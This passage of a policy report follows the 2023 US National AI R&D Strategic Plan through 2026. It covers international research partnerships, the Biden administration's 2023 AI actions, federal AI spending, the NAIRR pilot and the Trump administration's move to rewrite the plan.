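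The patent office's entry shows how agencies handled rivals in practice. The office belongs to a forum of the world's five largest patent offices, which includes China's. In June 2023 the forum completed a study comparing how its members examine AI inventions. Taking part was probably sensible, since patent examination is a low-risk subject and cooperation helps inventors who file in several countries, but the office could have done so without Strategy 9.

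### The partnerships in 2025 and 2026

Research with the Quad continued under President Trump. NSF and its counterparts in the other three countries had agreed on a joint programme on AI and farming in September 2024, under President Biden. CSIRO's *AI projects for future ready agriculture under Quad initiative* (2026) announced the first six projects in February 2026. Each project must include researchers from at least three Quad countries, and five include all four. NSF is contributing $2.4 million and the other agencies $4 million. One team is building drones and ground robots to spot disease in apple orchards, and another is building a phone app to identify pests. NSF's announcement emphasises crop yields and national productivity and does not mention trustworthy AI. The programme is separate from the standards groups that the 2023 plan cites.

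The Australian partnership on responsible AI looks less active. CSIRO lists only the six projects from 2023, and NSF has archived its call for proposals. AIP's *The Week of April 21, 2025* (2025) reported that NSF began ending grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion in April 2025, which would make a new call on responsible AI awkward for the agency. Nothing suggests that the Australian projects were among those grants.

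Cooperation with the European Union has suffered most. In January 2023, *Statement by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2023) announced joint research in five areas: extreme weather, emergency response, health, electricity grids and agriculture. Fourteen months later, the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024) showed that the two sides were still defining milestones in several of these areas. In March 2025, *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump*, from the Polish think tank PISM, predicted that the council, the ministerial forum that oversaw the research, would most likely stop meeting without being formally abolished. The German Marshall Fund's *Where Transatlantic AI Cooperation Can Still Work* includes a call to consider "reviving" the research, which implies that it has lapsed.

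The two sides have tried to rebuild the relationship, and in April 2026 they were negotiating a dialogue on digital regulation, according to Table.Media's *Digital Regulation* (2026). But by August, Scott's *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust* (2026) described even some areas of shared interest as "non-starters". Scott blames a wider loss of trust and treats President Trump's attempt to annex Greenland as the turning point.

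In *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), the Brussels think tank CERRE argues that the second Trump administration sees allies mainly as "export destinations", and it criticizes the Biden administration more mildly for the same attitude. The 2023 plan at least offered allies shared research in return for their help in restricting rivals. Without that offer, they have less reason to help. In November 2026, Euronews reported European opposition to plans for the US-led AI alliance (*Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance*, 2026).

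In September 2026 the United States and China were planning to seek a dialogue on their shared concerns about AI, according to Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026). The council had been wary of this direction in relations with China.

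## The plan among the AI actions of 2023, and what followed

The research plan was one of many AI actions the Biden administration took in 2023, and it was among the least forceful. Research can take years to affect a product, and ChatGPT already had a mass audience, so the White House also turned to quicker tools: grants, public tests, promises from companies and finally an executive order. The table lists the main actions. Several of the dates come from *Summer of AI Action*, a chronology by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

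| Date in 2023 | Action | What it offered that a research plan could not |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | A method that any organisation could start using at once |
| January | Roadmap for the NAIRR | A design for one particular facility |
| 4 May | Seven new research institutes | $140 million |
| 4 May | Public testing of AI models at DEF CON, a hacker conference | A search for faults in systems already in use |
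| 4 May | Promise of draft rules for federal agencies' own use of AI | Binding duties, at least for the government |
| 21 July | Voluntary commitments by seven AI companies | Promises about safety and security from developers of leading models |
| 30 October | Executive Order 14110 | Orders to agencies, with deadlines, and reporting duties for developers |

The May grants brought the number of National AI Research Institutes to 25, according to the White House. The institutes work on AI for fields such as agriculture, energy and cybersecurity. The plan covers this kind of research, but NSF announced the grants 19 days before the plan came out.

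The DEF CON test took place that August, three months after its announcement. Visitors looked for faults in models from companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, said that many people queued for over an hour and that the systems running the contest crashed periodically because they were overloaded. She saw such events as a way both to find faults and to teach the public about the risks.

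The White House released the research plan on 23 May as part of a second package, which was mostly about gathering information. It also released an Education Department report on AI in teaching and held a listening session with workers from call centres, warehouses and other workplaces about how employers use technology to monitor them. The most ambitious item was a call for comments on a National AI Strategy.

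### The National AI Strategy and the executive order

The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information; National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had 29 questions, on subjects from greenhouse gases to competition between AI companies. One question was whether voluntary or mandatory oversight would help, with registration, certification and licensing as possible models. The research plan had left such matters to others. Comments were due by 7 July 2023, but the national AI strategy they were meant to inform does not seem to have appeared before President Biden left office in January 2025.

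Much of the coordination came instead from Executive Order 14110. In it, President Biden directed agencies to develop safety standards and address algorithmic discrimination, and required the developers of the most powerful models to report to the government.

The order and the plan overlap on the NAIRR, red teaming, testbeds and privacy technology. The overlap is weak evidence that the order's drafters borrowed from the plan, since in two clear cases the order names a different source. It directed NSF to launch a NAIRR pilot in line with the task force's recommendations, and it directed NIST to write a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI. Both sources dated from January 2023. The order added a timetable, which gave NSF, for example, 90 days to launch the pilot.

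### What the plan demands of agencies

The plan has no budget, sets no deadlines, and does not rank its nine strategies by priority. It comes closest to a ranking in Strategy 1, which describes research on assurance and trust, the concern of Strategies 3 and 4, as "of particular importance". The National Science and Technology Council did not say what share of the money such research should get, or what agencies should cut to pay for it.

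OSTP and the Office of Management and Budget normally issue a memo each year on research priorities for the next budget. The memo gives agencies firmer direction than the plan does, because the budget office then reviews their spending requests. The memo for fiscal 2024, issued in July 2022, already included trustworthy AI, so on this point the plan repeated advice that agencies had received ten months earlier.

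The plan's seven metrics do not make it much more demanding, and none of them measures safety. A metric for Strategy 4 might have counted the testing methods that correctly predicted a system's failures in use.

The council promised to include the metrics in future progress reports. The 2024 report has a chart of spending, which is the first metric, but no section on the others.

### Federal spending on AI research

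The government divides its AI research spending into "Core AI", which covers projects mainly about AI, and "AI Crosscut", which covers the AI share of projects mainly about something else, such as robotics or large data sets. The figures for the 2024 request come from ExecutiveGov's *New Report Shows Increasing Investments by Federal Government Entities*, and the rest come from the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). Fiscal years start in October of the previous calendar year.

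| Fiscal year | Core AI | AI Crosscut | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, requested | $1.9 billion | $1.2 billion | $3.1 billion |
| 2024, actual | $2.24 billion | $1.67 billion | $3.91 billion |
| 2025, estimated | $2.36 billion | $1.83 billion | $4.19 billion |
| 2026, requested | $1.83 billion | $0.99 billion | $2.82 billion |

For earlier years, GovWin's *AI R&D in the FY 2023 NITRD Budget Supplement* gives requests of $1.7 billion for 2022 and $1.8 billion for 2023. These figures may cover only core AI, so part of the jump to $3.1 billion could come from a change in what the government counted.

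The plan could not have led to the $3.1 billion request either, because President Biden sent the request to Congress in March 2023, two months before the plan came out. The 2025 budget was the first that the plan could have shaped from the start. Estimated spending rose by 7 percent that year, a modest increase given how quickly interest in AI was growing.

The 2026 request is a third lower than the 2025 estimate but only 9 percent lower than the 2024 request. The comparison with the estimate exaggerates the cut because, as the National Science and Technology Council points out, actual spending tends to exceed requests in high-priority fields. The council also attributes part of the fall to efficiency savings. Some agencies would lose far more than others. NSF, which funds much of the computer science research done at universities, would have 42 percent less for AI research than in 2025,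 while NIST would keep nearly all of its $55 million. Congress decides the final amounts.

In July 2026 the administration pledged $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Overall federal research funding was still set to fall in 2027. The pledge may also do little for the plan's goals, because it supports using AI to do science rather than studying AI itself.

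A more basic problem is that the budget tables divide spending by agency and technical field rather than by the plan's nine strategies. They don't show how much the government spends on AI safety, or whether the amount changed after May 2023.

### What agencies said they did

A table in the 2024 progress report shows which of 21 agencies and offices worked on each strategy. It lists 18 for Strategy 1, on long-term research. The two strategies most concerned with checking AI systems had the fewest participants, with 11 each for Strategy 4, on safety and security, and Strategy 6, on standards and tests.

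That gap suggests neglect but does not prove it. A mark means only "some level of effort", according to the National Science and Technology Council, so an office with one small project gets the same mark as DARPA. Some agencies also have little reason to study AI safety. The Census Bureau, for instance, needs AI mainly to process its own data.

The report cannot support the council's description of the overall picture as a "comprehensive response" to the 2023 plan. It covers 2020 to 2024, and the plan did not exist for most of that time. The council also sorted the work under the nine strategies afterwards, and headings as broad as "long-term investments" would fit almost any AI project. One entry under Strategy 1 is a Census Bureau project that compares satellite images to find new housing. The bureau has to update its records before the 2030 census, so it would very likely have done this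 without a national plan.

The same passage of the report praises the "noteworthy continuity" of federal AI research under several administrations. If agencies were already doing this work, the continuity counts against the idea that the plan caused the work. Better evidence of the plan's influence would be a programme that changed direction after May 2023 and whose managers cited the plan as the reason.

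### The NAIRR pilot

The National AI Research Resource is the clearest case of a recommendation that the government carried out. It is meant for researchers at universities, which cannot afford the computing power that large companies use. The idea took about three years to go from law to working service:

1. In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NSF to set up a task force on whether such a resource was feasible.
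2. The task force published its roadmap in January 2023.
3. The research plan endorsed the idea that May and supplied metrics for it.
4. Executive Order 14110 gave NSF its 90-day deadline in October.
5. NSF launched the pilot in January 2024.

By August 2026 the NAIRR had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, in every state, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Thirteen federal agencies and 28 private contributors had supplied resources. The 2023 metrics call for numbers like these, which show that the pilot reached many people but not what the researchers discovered or whether any of it made AI more trustworthy.

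The plan played a small part in this success. The task force designed the resource, the order set the date, and agencies and companies provided the computers. Support from both parties helps explain why the NAIRR outlasted the order that launched it. The Trump administration adopted the pilot in 2025, and NSF then announced an operations centre to expand on it. As of January 2026, the NAIRR still had no permanent basis in law. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) lists a bill that would provide one, the CREATE AI Act. The committee passed the bill in 2024, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025.

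### The move to rewrite the plan

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation did not cancel the research plan, whose legal basis is the 2020 Act. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which called for an AI Action Plan to sustain American dominance in the field.

On 29 April, the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025), issued for OSTP, invited ideas on how the 2023 plan could be "rewritten" to make the United States the "unrivaled world leader" in AI. It gives a dozen examples of possible priorities, including new kinds of hardware, AI for scientific discovery, and AI for national security. The examples also cover standards, security and reliability, but not ethics, fairness or international collaboration.

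The notice argues that government should fund research that industry is unlikely to pay for, and it applies this principle to defence, infrastructure and basic science. The principle is sound, but it also seems to cover much of what the notice leaves out. For example, a biased hiring system mostly harms the people it rejects, so the company that sells it has a weak incentive to study the problem.

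NITRD published 333 responses, about five times as many as in 2022 (NITRD, *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*, 2025). The Computing Community Consortium, which had influenced the 2023 plan, was among the groups that encouraged researchers to respond (Gill, *Call for Input*, 2025).

One response, *Comments to OSTP and NITRD* (2025), came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. It recommends making "unlocking AI" the guiding goal of federal research. In 2022, by contrast, the Association for Computing Machinery's policy committee wanted a focus on ethics and safety. The two positions are not complete opposites, since ITIF also wants research that links a system's technical design to its performance, which is close to Strategy 6's concern with useful measurement.

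ITIF observes that the plan has always reflected the priorities of the administration in power. That is true of its emphasis and wording, but the strategies had remained through two changes of party in the White House. The 2025 notice was a sharper break because it proposed rewriting the plan, while earlier notices had proposed updating it.

### What the AI Action Plan adds

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), released on 23 July, recommends publishing a new research plan, with OSTP in the lead. AIP reported two priorities for the new plan: research to advance what AI can do, and "fundamental advancements" in interpretability, control and robustness.

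Interpretability means understanding how an AI system works, control means keeping it under human control, and robustness means that it can withstand attacks. The 2023 plan already covers interpretability and robustness in its passages on explanation and adversarial attacks, but it dropped the earlier plans' research on confining AI systems and checking that they keep to their designers' goals. By proposing research on control, an administration that rejected much of President Biden's AI policy proposed to restore part of the safety research that his plan had cut.

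Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) reports that the administration's September 2025 research memo also includes the "interpretability, controllability, and steerability" of AI systems. Agencies use such memos to prepare their budgets, so inclusion in the memo may matter more than a mention in a future plan.

Fairness research has fared worse. The Action Plan recommends that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. Strategies 3 and 6 of the 2023 plan rely heavily on that framework, so a replacement plan that followed this recommendation would probably devote much less space to discrimination and other social harms.

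### The plan's standing in December 2026

OSTP does not appear to have published a replacement by early December 2026, 19 months after the notice and about six months after the three-year deadline in the Act. In January 2026 the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee could cite only the request for comments as a step towards one. In August, Stan (2026) wrote in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that OSTP still owed an AI plan, but did not specify which one. The White House's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, displays the Action Plan most prominently and lists executive orders as recent as June 2026, but does not feature a new research plan.

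Despite the delay to the research plan, OSTP met a different legal requirement in August 2026 with the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), which guides federal research related to defence and security. Many other items in the Action Plan are also unfinished. By the Wilson Center's count, the administration had completed a public output for seven of the 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54.

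The 2023 plan is therefore still the latest one under the Act, and it remained on NITRD's website in September 2026. But it has lost most of its authority. When the National Science and Technology Council, which issued the plan, explained its AI spending to Congress in May 2026, it cited the Action Plan as the source of its priorities.

Even so, much of the 2023 plan survives in that document under other names. The National Science and Technology Council lists six focus areas for AI research: next-generation AI, human-AI collaboration, security and resilience, data and testbeds, standards, and partnerships, including international ones. These areas and a separate category for education and the workforce correspond to eight of the nine strategies. Strategy 3, on ethical, legal and societal implications, has no counterpart. Some of the wording is nearly identical. The 2023 summary of Strategy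 1 and the matching 2026 text both call for foundational work on perception, representation, learning and reasoning, but the newer text omits "responsible" innovation and the risks of generative AI.
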